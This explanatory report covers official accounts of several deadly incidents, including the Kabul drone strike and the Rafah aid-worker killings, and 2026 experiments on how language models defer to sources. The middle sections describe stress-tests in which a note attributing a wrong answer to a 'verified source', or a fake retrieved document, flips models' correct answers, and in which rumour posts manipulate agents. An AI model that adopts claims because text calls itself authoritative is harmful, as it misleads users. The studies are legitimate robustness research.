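| Authorities never produced the remnants | 5 | 93% |
| Analysis of the 17 rockets | 0.5 | 86% |

It would be rash to assign the damage a ratio much above 10. In August 2022, Israel blamed Islamic Jihad for several deadly explosions in Gaza. AP journalists who examined two of the sites saw none of the usual signs of an Israeli strike, but the Israeli military later took responsibility for one of the two.

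The death toll is less settled than the cause. The health ministry's final figure was 471, the director of al-Shifa hospital estimated about 250, and US intelligence put the total between 100 and 300, probably near the low end. Airwars has identified at least 63 of the dead. It still listed responsibility as "contested" in October 2025, but it had focused on finding the victims and had not investigated the cause in depth. In WNYC's *Questions still swirl around Al Ahli Arab Hospital blast in Gaza*, Vanderbilt University political scientist Andres Gannon doubted that open-source evidence would ever fully resolve the question.

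### The Kabul drone strike

On August 29, 2021, as US forces were leaving Afghanistan, an American drone fired a missile at a Toyota Corolla in a Kabul courtyard. Three days earlier, an Islamic State suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. The US military announced it had stopped another attack. Officials said the car had visited an Islamic State safe house, and that secondary explosions after the missile hit showed it had been carrying explosives.

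Neighbours and relatives reported almost immediately that children were dead. The Pentagon acknowledged those reports but kept defending the choice of target. On September 1, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the attack a "righteous strike".

The official account was wrong about who was in the car and what it carried, though nobody disputed that an explosion had happened, where it was, or who had caused it. On September 10 the *New York Times* identified the driver as Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. Security camera footage from the organisation's office showed him and colleagues loading containers of water, which the drone's operators may have mistaken for explosives. Weapons experts who looked at pictures of the courtyard saw no sign of a second large blast.

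The military cited secondary explosions as evidence that the car had carried explosives, but this evidence was weak. Suppose that a car full of explosives would produce a visible second burst 90% of the time, and that a missile hitting an ordinary car in a courtyard would do so 40% of the time, because of petrol or a gas tank. Seeing a second burst would then multiply the odds that the car held explosives by only 2.25. The military's review of the strike concluded that a propane tank was the most likely explanation for the burst.

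On September 17 the military admitted that the strike had been a mistake and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. This matched the footage and the families' accounts. Military documents that the *New York Times* later obtained showed that analysts had reported possible civilian casualties within minutes of the strike, and had concluded within three hours that at least three children were dead. The military's public statements had therefore been more confident than its information justified.

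The central facts are no longer in serious dispute, but people still disagree about blame. No American faced disciplinary action, and 50 members of Congress called for a review of military practices.

### The aid workers near Rafah

Before dawn on March 23, 2025, Israeli soldiers near Rafah, in southern Gaza, fired on a group of emergency vehicles, including five ambulances and a fire engine. They killed 15 aid workers, eight of them from the Palestine Red Crescent Society. Rescuers recovered most of the bodies from a mass grave a week later.

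The Israeli military said its troops had fired on vehicles that were advancing suspiciously, without headlights or emergency signals, and that militants were among the dead. The claim about the lights was important because soldiers in a war zone have more reason to think they are under attack when unlit vehicles approach at night.

The military's statement about the lights was also easy to check against any video of the convoy, and one of the medics, Rifaat Radwan, had filmed it. His phone was found with his body, and on April 4 the *New York Times* published the recording. It shows clearly marked vehicles with their headlights and emergency lights on before gunfire is heard. The next day, the military conceded that its statement had been mistaken.

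An army inquiry in April blamed professional failures and an "operational misunderstanding", and the army dismissed a deputy commander. It maintained that six of the dead belonged to Hamas but published no evidence. The Red Crescent rejected the inquiry. Palestinian officials also accused the soldiers of executing aid workers at close range, which the army denied.

The phone video is close to conclusive about the lights, but it has much less bearing on whether any of the dead belonged to Hamas. The claim that some did came from the same military that had just got a basic fact wrong, so it needs separate evidence. The military's mistake about the lights doesn't disprove that claim. Even if the claim were true, it would not show that anyone in the convoy had threatened the soldiers.

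Without Radwan's phone, the public would have had to choose between the soldiers' account and the few survivors' account. Some people would have believed the survivors, but the army would have had much less reason to correct itself.

### The shooting of Alex Pretti

On January 24, 2026, two US Customs and Border Protection officers shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse, during an immigration operation in Minneapolis. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees the agency, said Pretti had approached officers with a handgun and that an agent had fired defensive shots after trying to disarm him. A DHS assistant secretary said it looked as though he had wanted to "massacre law enforcement".

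Several people filmed the shooting, and their videos were online the same day. In the videos, Pretti is filming with his phone. He steps between an agent and a woman the agent has pushed, and the agent pepper-sprays him. Several agents force him to the ground. One pulls a gun from Pretti's holster and moves away, and about a second later another agent opens fire. Two agents fired at least ten shots in about five seconds.

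The federal account contained several claims, and they did not all fail:

| Part of the federal account | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Pretti had a handgun | True; he had a permit, and video shows an agent removing it |
| He approached officers with it | Contradicted; he was holding a phone, and the gun was in its holster |
| He struggled with agents | Partly supported; he tried to pull away, but made no visible threat |
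| Agents fired in self-defence | Contested; he was no longer armed, but agents had just shouted that he had a gun |
| He wanted to massacre officers | Officials offered no evidence beyond what he was carrying |

Reuters, the BBC, CNN, the *Guardian* and the *New York Times* all concluded that he was holding a phone, not a gun. They examined much of the same footage, so their agreement mainly guards against a mistake by one newsroom. Stronger corroboration comes from the footage having been shot by several cameras, and from two witnesses who swore in statements that day that they had not seen him brandish a weapon.

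Three days after the shooting, Customs and Border Protection sent Congress a preliminary report based partly on body camera footage. It described a struggle, an agent repeatedly yelling "He's got a gun!", and shots about five seconds later. It did not repeat the claim that Pretti had approached officers with a handgun. An AI system answering questions about the shooting that week could have cited this report as evidence against the department's first statement.

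What the first shooter knew is still disputed. He was in a position to see his colleague take the gun, but nobody outside the investigation can tell whether he noticed. The agents' body-camera footage, from at least four angles, might help. In February the FBI refused to share its evidence with Minnesota's investigators, and the state sued the federal government in March. The county medical examiner classified the death as a homicide, which means that another person caused it, whether or not that was a crime.

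### Why the cases don't give a rate

People remember Kabul, Rafah and Minneapolis because strong evidence overturned what officials had said. Denials that were true, or that were false but never exposed, attract far less notice, so these cases don't show that government accounts fail three times out of four.

Governments with the same number of famous reversals can have very different rates of dishonesty or error. Suppose two governments each issue 1,000 denials. The first makes 50 false ones, and outsiders expose 10% of them. The second makes 500 false ones, but controls the press and access to the sites so tightly that outsiders expose only 1%. Each government has five known false denials, although the second one's denials are ten times as likely to be false.

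Counting only the cases that later evidence settled would help, but those cases aren't typical either. An event on a Minneapolis street is more likely to be filmed than one on a road outside Rafah before dawn. If officials are more careful when they expect cameras, the settled cases make them look more truthful than they are elsewhere. Investigators may also focus mostly on accounts that already look suspicious, which would make officials look less truthful than they are.

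### What the larger records show

The best systematic evidence concerns civilian deaths in the American-led air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, which began in 2014. The coalition acknowledged killing about 1,400 civilians. Airwars, working largely from local reports, estimates that coalition strikes probably killed about 8,000 to 13,000. By that estimate, the coalition acknowledged 11% to 18% of the deaths.

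The gap between the two counts doesn't measure the share of official statements that were false. A few very deadly strikes could account for much of the gap. Local sources can exaggerate a toll or blame the wrong air force. The coalition also labelled many reports "non-credible" because it lacked the information to match them to a strike, which doesn't show that nobody died.

Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal came closer to measuring a rate in a 2017 investigation for the *New York Times Magazine*. They visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq. In parts of the region they tried to find every strike, including those that had killed no civilians, which avoids much of the selection problem. They found that about one coalition strike in five had killed a civilian, while the coalition's figures implied one in 157.

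If both figures applied to the same set of strikes, the coalition would have acknowledged only about 3% of those that killed civilians. It would have stayed silent about the other 97% and about nearly all the strikes that killed no civilians, so silence would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.97. Someone who started with a 20% credence that a strike had killed civilians should lower it only to 19.5% when the coalition stays silent. An AI system should therefore treat the missing admission as very weak evidence that no civilians died.

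The 1 in 157 figure covered all of Iraq, while the survey covered a few heavily bombed areas, where deaths may have been more common. Some coalition reviews were also unfinished. But even if only one strike in 20 across Iraq had killed someone, the coalition would still have acknowledged fewer than one in seven of the deadly strikes.

Khan later obtained more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties, which the *New York Times* published in 2021. The military had accepted 216 of the reports (about 16%) as credible. Its reviews were often too limited to show that the other 84% were false. Investigators visited the site in only one case and interviewed survivors or witnesses in two. They relied mainly on the military's video and strike records, which often couldn't show who was inside a building. When Khan went to the sites of some rejected reports,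 she found civilian deaths that the reviewers had missed.

More thorough inquiries don't always agree, so some official accounts can't be checked against a settled answer. After an American air strike on the Afghan village of Azizabad in 2008, a US Central Command investigation found that 33 of the 55 people killed were civilians. Investigations by the United Nations, the Afghan government and the country's human rights commission put the number of civilians killed at between 78 and 92.

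All these records concern strikes that the United States or its allies mostly admitted carrying out. They suggest that one military, in one kind of war, seldom acknowledged the civilian deaths its air attacks caused. They can't show how often governments falsely deny firing, which was the main question at Al-Ahli, or how often a police agency misdescribes a shooting. They also don't separate lies from ignorance, which matters for judging the next statement because an honest military that hasn't visited the site may become more accurate once it does.

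To measure how often denials are false, researchers would have to list accusations as they arise, record each government's first response, and follow up every case, including those that nobody filmed. Some cases would still lack enough evidence either way. If 20 of 100 denials proved false, 30 proved true and 50 stayed unsettled, the rate of false denials could be anywhere from 20% to 70%.

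## Do language models trust authorities too much?

Nobody has measured how often official denials are false, so an AI system can't look this up. When a ministry and a witness disagree, the weight a model gives each depends largely on tendencies it learned in training. One of these may be source deference, or accepting a claim because of who is said to have made it, whatever the other evidence. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that many models do this, and that they respond more to how authoritative a source sounds than to how reliable it is.

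### Which sources do models favour?

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They used fictional people, buildings and companies so that no model could already know the answers. Each question came with two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose A or B. Each model saw all 7,440 conflicts in both orders, because models often favour an option for its position.

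The researchers first recorded how probable each model made answer A when neither table had a source. They then attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, social media account or named person, and measured the change:

source preference = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources)

Suppose a model assigns claim A a 50% probability over claim B when neither has a source, and 65% when A is attributed to a government agency and B to a social media account. The source labels then shift the probability 15 percentage points toward the agency's claim.

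All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one without. Eleven ranked government and newspapers above people and social media accounts, and the combined ranking put government first and newspapers second. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

A model's ranking of sources can be consistent but have little effect on its answers. In Gemma-3-4B, one of the smaller models, setting a government agency against a social media account moved the probability by only 3.4 points.

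For facts such as someone's date of birth, a civil registry is probably a better guide than a stranger's post. The same ranking would do harm if a model applied it to the market explosion, where the government is accused and the strangers filmed the smoke. Schuster and colleagues say they are describing the models' preferences rather than recommending them, and that special interests can capture institutions.

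Most models seldom chose "Can't be answered" when the researchers added that option, although two conflicting tables about an invented person give little basis for an answer. When the sources were named, nine of the 13 models gave the option an average probability below 13%, and only Qwen2.5-14B gave it more than 50%.

Repetition reversed the models' preference for the government over social media. When two social media accounts each supplied the same table and a government agency supplied a conflicting one, every model favored the social media table, and the preference shifted by an average of 34 points. Printing one account's table twice shifted the preference almost as much, by 30 points. But when a single table named both accounts as its source, the preference shifted by only 6 points and the models still favored the government's table.

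This is nearly the opposite of how models should weigh evidence, and the same weakness leads them to treat copied news stories as confirmation. In the market case, such a model might side with the ministry or the residents depending on whose statement the search happened to return twice.

### A note from a "verified source"

Tests with fictional facts show which source a model favors when it has no prior information. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) tested whether a source can make a model abandon a correct answer. They gave eight models trivia questions with two possible answers, first alone and then with a note attributing the wrong answer to "the verified source". They measured the flip rate, which is the share of correct answers that became wrong when the note was added.

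In seven of the eight models, the note turned between 45% and 88% of correct answers into wrong ones. The wording made a large difference. Google's open model Gemma-4 answered wrongly about 13% of the time when the note was hedged, 21% when it was more assertive, and 67% when it cited a verified source. In another test, the researchers put the wrong answer in a block formatted like a retrieved document. This misled the models less than the note did, but four open models still answered wrongly between 41% and 70% of the time.

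Changing an answer to match a note can be rational. GPT-5.4 got about 92% of the questions right without a note. With only two options, it should switch, on average, to any source that is right more than 92% of the time, and a source that had actually been verified might be. But the models' only evidence of verification was the word "verified", which anyone can type on a web page.

The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a flip rate of 0.6%. The researchers' software couldn't read an answer in about 23% of Gemini's responses, but that share was the same with and without the note, so the unreadable responses probably don't explain the low flip rate. Kumar and Chopra treat Gemini as a real outlier and don't explain why it differs.

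A model that resists sources on trivia questions may handle news badly, though. If no source could change its answers, it would still deny that US forces had captured Maduro.

### More senior experts, larger errors

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added one line to exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, saying that a certain person "thinks the answer is" a particular option. They varied that person's rank, which in medicine ranged from first-year student to board-certified physician. They tested 11 open models with up to 32 billion parameters.

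The table shows the percentage of MedQA medical exam questions that a small DeepSeek-R1 model answered correctly. Without any endorsement, it scored 54%.

| Who endorsed an answer | After a correct endorsement | After a wrong endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 42 | 52 |
| Third-year medical student | 49 | 51 |
| Chief medical resident | 66 | 45 |
| Board-certified physician | 92 | 19 |

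A physician knows more than a first-year student, so it makes sense for the model to respond more to the physician. But the model's score depended almost entirely on whether the physician was right, so a single line from the physician, with no reason given, seems to have replaced most of the model's own judgement. The student's correct answers lowered the score, perhaps because the model took a beginner's support as a reason to look for a different answer.

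The model also became more confident when the physician endorsed a wrong answer. Mammen and colleagues measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over several answers and low when it concentrates that probability on one. Wrong endorsements from the three junior ranks raised entropy by 0.11 to 0.13, so the model became less sure. Wrong endorsements from the physician lowered it by 0.26, and four out of five answers were then wrong. If the same happens with news, users can't rely on a chatbot's confidence to tell when it has merely adopted an official's view.

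The mathematics results are harder to interpret. Without endorsements, the models got between 18% and 36% of those questions right, while random guessing among five options would get about 20%. Qwen-2.5-14B did better after a professor endorsed a wrong answer than with no endorsement, so the added line may have affected the model in ways other than changing its view of the source.

Mammen and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models, which normally work through a problem in writing before they answer, are about as susceptible as other models. Their method gives only limited support for this, because they measured the probability of each answer letter without letting the models write anything first. A model that had worked through the case might have noticed that the physician was wrong.

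### Agreeing with users is a separate problem

Developers already train models against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a claim because the user made it. This training might be expected to reduce deference to sources too. To see whether sycophancy and deference to sources go together, Kumar and Chopra compared how models responded to the note from a verified source and to a user who claimed to be a domain expert and was "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer.

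The last two columns show how many percentage points each message added to the rate of wrong answers. These figures come from a different set of questions than the flip rates.

| Model | Flip rate (%) | Added by the source | Added by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5 | 79.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4 | 79.3 | 20.8 |
| Gemma-4 | 62.9 | 78.1 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7 | 34.5 | −3.1 |
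| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | −0.1 | −1.4 |

Grok and GPT-5.4 hardly ever deferred to the user but often deferred to the source. The gap was smaller in Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1, and OLMo-2 deferred to both about equally.

"Verified" is a stronger word than "pretty sure", which might account for some of the difference. A later test on three open models kept the sentence the same and changed only whether the speaker was "a verified expert source" or "the user". The models still gave more wrong answers when the speaker was the expert source, by 20 to 50 points.

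The researchers also examined the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text as a model processes it. They averaged the activations for prompts with the source's note and subtracted the average for prompts without it. The difference is a direction in the space of activations that represents the source's endorsement. They calculated another direction for the user's endorsement, then removed one or the other while the model was answering.

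| Model | Wrong source: source direction removed | Wrong source: user direction removed | Wrong user: source direction removed | Wrong user: user direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | −70 | −11 | −17 | −42 |
| GPT-OSS | −78 | −9 | +8 | −16 |
| OLMo-3.1 | −64 | 0 | −37 | −34 |

(Changes in the rate of agreement with the wrong answer, in percentage points.)

Removing the user direction barely reduced deference to sources, which is good evidence that a developer can fix sycophancy without reducing deference to sources. The separation is weaker in reverse, since removing the source direction in OLMo-3.1 reduced agreement with users about as much as removing the user direction did. The researchers excluded OLMo-2 from the comparison because removing a direction that should have been irrelevant also reduced its deference to sources.

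A chatbot that resists a user who insists that the air force bombed the market may still accept a web page that calls its own denial verified. Developers need to test chatbots with both insistent users and pages that call their own claims verified.

### Do models favour the reliable sources?

Deferring to sources would do less harm if models deferred mostly to good ones. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested this on real news sites. They began with three rules, which they call axioms:

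- A model should change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one (source discernment).
- It should change its answer more when the claim would bring it closer to the truth (truth discernment).
- It should keep an answer that is already correct (correct defence).

In a survey of 299 American chatbot users, most agreed with all three, and most said they would trust a model less if it broke them.

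The researchers then ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models. In each trial, a model answered a question with a number, was told what number a particular site gave, and answered again. The site's number was either correct, or too high or too low by a factor of two or three. For example, Africa has 54 countries, so the site's number for that question could be 18, 27, 54, 108 or 162. The 132 sites ranged from obscure to popular, and from unreliable to reliable on a scale that combines several organisations' ratings.

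The first two measures in the table are correlations between the size of a model's change and the factor that should have determined it. A perfect score is 1, and a model whose changes were unrelated to that factor would score 0.

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct answers kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78 |
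| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.03 | 0.16 | 56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53 |

No model scored above 0.06 on source discernment. This means that when two sites of different reliability made the same claim, the models shifted more in response to the more reliable one only 51% or 52% of the time. Larger and newer models generally did better on the other two measures, but not consistently on this one.

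Popularity had about twice the influence of reliability on how far models moved, but both had tiny rank correlations with it, at 0.07 and 0.03. Squaring these shows that popularity accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in the ranks, and reliability for about 0.1%.

Scoring a model on the second and third axioms requires the true figure, which the model may not know. Without it, the model can't tell which claims would bring it closer to the truth, and when a good source contradicts its answer, it should sometimes give that answer up even if it happens to be right. Part of GPT-5's lead may therefore come from knowing more facts. The first axiom doesn't have this problem, since a model can consider a site's reputation without knowing the answer. But a site's general reputation may be a poor guide to trivia, because an outlet that lies about elections may still be accurate about the number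 of African countries.

### Consistent rankings, poor judgement

Schuster and colleagues compared different types of source and found that models rank them in a stable order. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared news sites with one another and found that models hardly distinguish good ones from bad. These findings are compatible, because a model can consistently rank newspapers above social media accounts without being able to tell which newspapers are reliable. Both studies also found that models favour popular outlets.

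The prompts also differed in how clearly they indicated the source's status. "Verified source", "board-certified physician" and the name of a government registry all make the speaker's status clear, but the name of a local news site doesn't, so the model has to recall what it knows about that site. Ashkinaze and colleagues told two models that a web search had "verified" what the site said, which made no significant difference. But that wording confirms only that the site made the claim, whereas Kumar and Chopra vouched for the source itself in their note.

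Poor knowledge of the sites is only part of the explanation. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate each site, the ratings correlated with the real ones at 0.41, so the models knew something about reliability. But the size of their changes correlated with their own ratings at only 0.46, and they often made large changes for a site they had just rated poorly.

Newer models show the same gap between identifying a good source and using that information. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models invented disputes between two sources, along with how often each source's earlier reports had been right. They swapped the two track records and measured how far the models' choices shifted. They also varied whether the reports were independent and whether the evidence fully identified the thing in dispute. The table gives the shift in percentage points for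 six models.

| Model | Identified the better record (%) | Records swapped | Independence varied | Evidence quality varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 1 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100 | 88 | 27 | 7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100 | 73 | 18 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99 | 33 | 55 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 6 | 70 | 9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All six models could nearly always say which source had the better record, but they ranged from ignoring the record to always following it. GPT-6 Sol, the newest OpenAI model in the group, sided with the source with the better record every time. Newer models may therefore no longer score near chance, as older ones did, when a prompt states the records outright, though search results seldom do.

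Zhang and colleagues treat these disputes as having no single correct answer, and it is often sensible to trust the source with the better track record. But a model that relied only on track records would trust a usually truthful government even when that government had a strong reason to lie. The quality of the evidence also had worryingly little influence on any of the six models.

### What reduces the problem?

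Some remedies only change the wording of the prompt. Ashkinaze and colleagues told models to rate a site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering, and to change their answer in proportion to that rating. Average source discernment rose from about 0.03 to 0.09. Asking models to check whether their first answer was correct helped them keep correct answers, and asking for step-by-step reasoning improved both truth-related measures.

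A prompt that described the task as Bayesian updating improved the models' source discernment, but it also made them update too far in general and abandon more correct answers. Telling a model to use Bayes' rule evidently doesn't ensure that it estimates sensible likelihood ratios.

Prompting was less effective against repetition. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition, which helped but usually didn't restore the original ranking. They then trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answers when a table was repeated as the original model gave when it wasn't. In the best case, this training combined with a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for a government source over no source.

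That method makes a model more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, because it preserves whatever ranking the model had before, including an undeserved preference for government. The researchers tried it only on this one small model and don't know whether it would work on realistic search results.

Other remedies change the model's activations. When Kumar and Chopra removed a direction associated with authority, Qwen3.5's agreement with wrong sources on trivia fell from 43% to 5%. Agreement fell less in three other models, from 60–83% to 44–64%, and barely changed in Gemma-4. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests did not fall significantly, but the samples were too small to rule out losses of 6 to 14 points.

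Mammen and colleagues got a similar result with a different method. They compared models' activations for correct answers written in an expert's style and in a beginner's, with no job titles in the text. Subtracting the difference from the models' activations made the models less likely to follow a physician's wrong answer. Models therefore seem to link an expert's title with an expert's way of writing, which suggests that they might trust a fluent, technical press release more because of its style alone.

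Removing an authority direction might also make a model ignore sources that are right. Kumar and Chopra did not test this, but they recommend that future work measure both how often a model rejects false claims and how well it uses true ones. For breaking news, using true claims well matters at least as much as rejecting false ones.

### What the tests leave out

These experiments use trivia, exam questions, statistics and invented facts, so the answers are either already known or made up. The sources have nothing to gain from a wrong answer, unlike an official accused of a military strike. A model could therefore do well on all of these tests without considering a speaker's interests.

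Most of the models are also old by the standards of December 2026. The newest model Ashkinaze and colleagues tested was GPT-5. Schuster and colleagues and Mammen and colleagues tested only open models, none larger than 72 billion parameters. Newer systems that search the web and reason before answering may behave quite differently. Models can still be misled about real events, however. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) used posts about six real events to get 12 of 14 models to accept more than 65% of unsupported rumours (*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*).

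None of these studies tests how models weigh an official denial against documentary evidence, and there may not yet be a published test that does. Zhang and colleagues come closest, because some of their disputes involve photographs, logs and audio recordings. But the models read descriptions of that material rather than the material itself, and the study varies the sources' track records but not what they stand to gain.

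Researchers could build such a test from events that strong evidence later settled. They would give a model the videos, images and statements available on a certain date, ask how likely the claim is to be true, and then ask again with the denial added or removed. The test would need both true and false denials, because otherwise a model that ignored every denial would get a perfect score.

The size of the change would show how much weight the model gives the denial. In the market case, after the photograph of the tail fin, a denial from a government that admits a fifth of its strikes should lower the model's credence that the government was responsible from 92% to about 90%. If the model drops to 60% instead, its odds have gone from 11.5 to 1 down to 1.5 to 1, so it has given the denial a likelihood ratio of about 0.13. That would be right for a government that denies 98% of the strikes it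 didn't carry out and only 13% of those it did.

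## How should an answer express its confidence?

A test of how far a denial changes a model's credence works only if the model can state that credence accurately. Users also need this accuracy. When a chatbot tells them that a bomb "probably" hit the market, they need to know roughly how probable that is and how often the claims it calls probable turn out to be true.

### Measuring calibration

A calibration curve is a simple way to check whether a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers group the system's answers by stated confidence, then plot the share of each group that proved true against the group's average confidence. If the system is well calibrated, about 65% of the answers given with 60% to 70% confidence are true, and the points lie along a diagonal line. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence.

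Expected calibration error reduces the curve to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are true, and 100 at 60%, of which 60 are true. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the error is 10 points. The result depends partly on how researchers group the answers.

Good calibration doesn't make a system useful by itself. If half the claims in a set are true, a system that answers "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated and tells its users nothing. The Brier score also penalises uninformative answers. It compares each stated probability with the outcome, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false:

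Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better, and answering "50%" every time gives a score of 0.25. Suppose investigators establish that a bomb hit the market, that the crew was aiming at the depot, and that 22 people died. The table shows the scores for three sets of answers from the first day.

| Claim | Outcome | Careful observer | Believes the rebels | Believes the government |
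|---|---|---|---|---|
| An air-dropped bomb hit the market | True | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| The air force meant to hit the market | False | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| At least 60 people died | False | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Brier score | | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Both partisans do worse than someone who answered "50%" throughout.

Overstating or understating confidence worsens the expected Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who is 70% confident in a claim and says so can expect a score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²). Claiming certainty would raise the expected score to 0.30, and saying 50% would raise it to 0.25.

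### When the truth comes late

An answer's stated confidence can be scored only once the outcome is known, and for developing events that can take a long time. Singh and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters in August that US military operations had killed 153 civilians in 2025, according to Pentagon assessments. A Pentagon report to Congress attributed all of those deaths to three strikes in Yemen in April 2025, so the public waited about 16 months for an answer from the military that had carried out the strikes. Even then, the Pentagon said only that the strikes had "more likely than not" harmed civilians, and as of February it was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen.

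A researcher who counted accusations as true only when the accused governments admitted them would penalise well-calibrated answers. Suppose a system gives 80% credence to each of 100 accusations, and 80 are true. The system is well calibrated, but if the governments admit only 20, the researcher would judge it far too confident. Training the system on the researcher's labels would teach it to defer to governments.

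Leaving out the unsettled cases avoids that mistake but probably makes the test easier, since settled cases aren't typical. Another option is to ask independent investigators for their credence long after the event and calculate the expected score from it, though this makes their biases part of the standard. If they settle on 0.9, an answer of 0.8 has an expected score of 0.10, close to the best possible 0.09.

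To test calibration, researchers also need claims about many separate events. Even with 100 unrelated claims at 70% confidence, a perfectly calibrated system could easily get from 61 to 79 right by chance. A thousand answers about one air strike are much weaker evidence than 100 unrelated claims, because they tend to be right or wrong together. Researchers should also record when the system gave each answer. Being 50% confident that the United States was responsible for the Minab strike was reasonable on the first evening, but far too low ten days later.

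### Words and percentages

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies advised policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent of the CIA, who helped write the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about a 65% chance of an attack, but the official had assumed a much lower one. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

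Kent proposed five phrases with fixed odds. He wanted to reserve "possible" for events that might happen but whose odds nobody could estimate, and to ban phrases like "serious possibility" and "barely possible". Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought this gave language a bogus precision. He conceded their point that many readers are poets too and won't notice the precise meaning. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a later CIA survey that found general agreement about "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

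The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) now sets the official vocabulary in a directive, ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The table compares the directive's terms with Kent's.

| ICD 203 term | Range (%) | Kent's term | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99 | Almost certain | 87–99 |
| Very likely | 80–95 | – | – |
| Likely | 55–80 | Probable | 63–87 |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55 | Chances about even | 40–60 |
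| Unlikely | 20–45 | Probably not | 20–40 |
| Very unlikely | 5–20 | – | – |
| Almost no chance | 1–5 | Almost certainly not | 2–12 |

A credence of 92% is "very likely" on one scale and "almost certain" on the other. Chatbot users have probably never seen either scale, so a chatbot that uses these words should put a percentage beside them, at least for the main claim.

The directive also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement, and it forbids combining a likelihood and a confidence level in one sentence. This matters because two claims with the same probability can rest on very different evidence. Someone who has watched a thousand tosses of a coin may give it a 50% chance of landing heads, and one more toss would hardly change that estimate. The same person may give a 50% chance that the United States hit the school in Minab because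 nobody has seen the weapon yet, and a single photograph could change that estimate greatly.

In practice, the separation has worked badly. According to a brief that the National Intelligence University completed in 2019, ICD 203 never defined the confidence levels, so agencies adopted different criteria, analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default, and senior readers couldn't tell what the levels meant. The brief also gives a nonsensical example, in which analysts say that an invasion is "almost certainly" coming tomorrow but that they have low confidence in that judgement. If the evidence is that poor, the probability should be lower.

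A writer in The Cipher Brief who has edited thousands of intelligence assessments also criticises the percentage bands. The writer recalls that only a tiny share of the assessments used the ICD 203 framework, and argues that nobody can predict human behaviour to within five percentage points. This is a fair criticism of the narrowest bands, but "likely" and "unlikely" each cover 25 points.

A chatbot could describe the basis for its confidence instead of labelling it "high", "moderate" or "low". For example, it could add that nobody has published footage of the weapon. ODNI similarly asks analysts to explain what causes their uncertainty, state the assumptions that matter most, and identify "indicators", meaning new facts that would change the judgement.

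### Thresholds and grades

United Nations inquiries usually report what they have "reasonable grounds to believe", as the UN mission did when it concluded that the United States had acted recklessly in Minab. This standard is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that criminal courts require for a conviction, and it doesn't correspond to a fixed probability. A finding that barely meets the standard gets the same wording as one with overwhelming evidence. When an inquiry makes no finding, readers can't assume that the claim is improbable, because the investigators may have lacked access.

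Airwars grades individual incidents using a general system described in its *Methodology*. An incident is "fair" if two or more credible sources report civilian harm and a military was probably or certainly active nearby. It is "weak" if there is only one source, "contested" if there are competing claims of responsibility, and "discounted" if the dead were probably combatants or someone else was probably responsible. It gets the top grade, "confirmed", only if a particular military or armed group has accepted responsibility.

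That requirement lets the accused party control the top grade. Two strikes can have equally good video, debris and witness evidence, but only the one that a government admits becomes "confirmed". Airwars noted that by June 2026 the United States had still not officially admitted causing civilian harm in Minab. The rule makes sense for an organisation that wants to track which governments take responsibility, but the grades therefore don't form a probability scale.

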